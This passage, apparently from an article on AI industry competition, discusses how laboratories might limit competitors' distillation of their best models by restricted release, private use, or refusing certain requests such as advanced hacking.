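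A laboratory can avoid the problem by not selling its best model, or by selling it to only a few customers. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, and Google did something similar with Gemini 4 Argon. If a laboratory kept a model to itself for a year, followers who depended on its answers would fall at least a year behind, and the laboratory could meanwhile use the model to make data for the next one. A laboratory can also protect a single skill. The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, so competitors can't collect its answers to them. Such refusals might be one reason Kimi K3 trails so far on hacking, although a shortage of computing power could have the same effect.

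So far, the need for revenue has limited this strategy. Lambert thinks no leading laboratory will soon risk withdrawing public access to its models, because selling that access is basic to its business. That could change if a model became good enough to do most AI research. Its developer might then gain more by using it privately than by selling its answers to competitors, and followers would have to assemble the data themselves.
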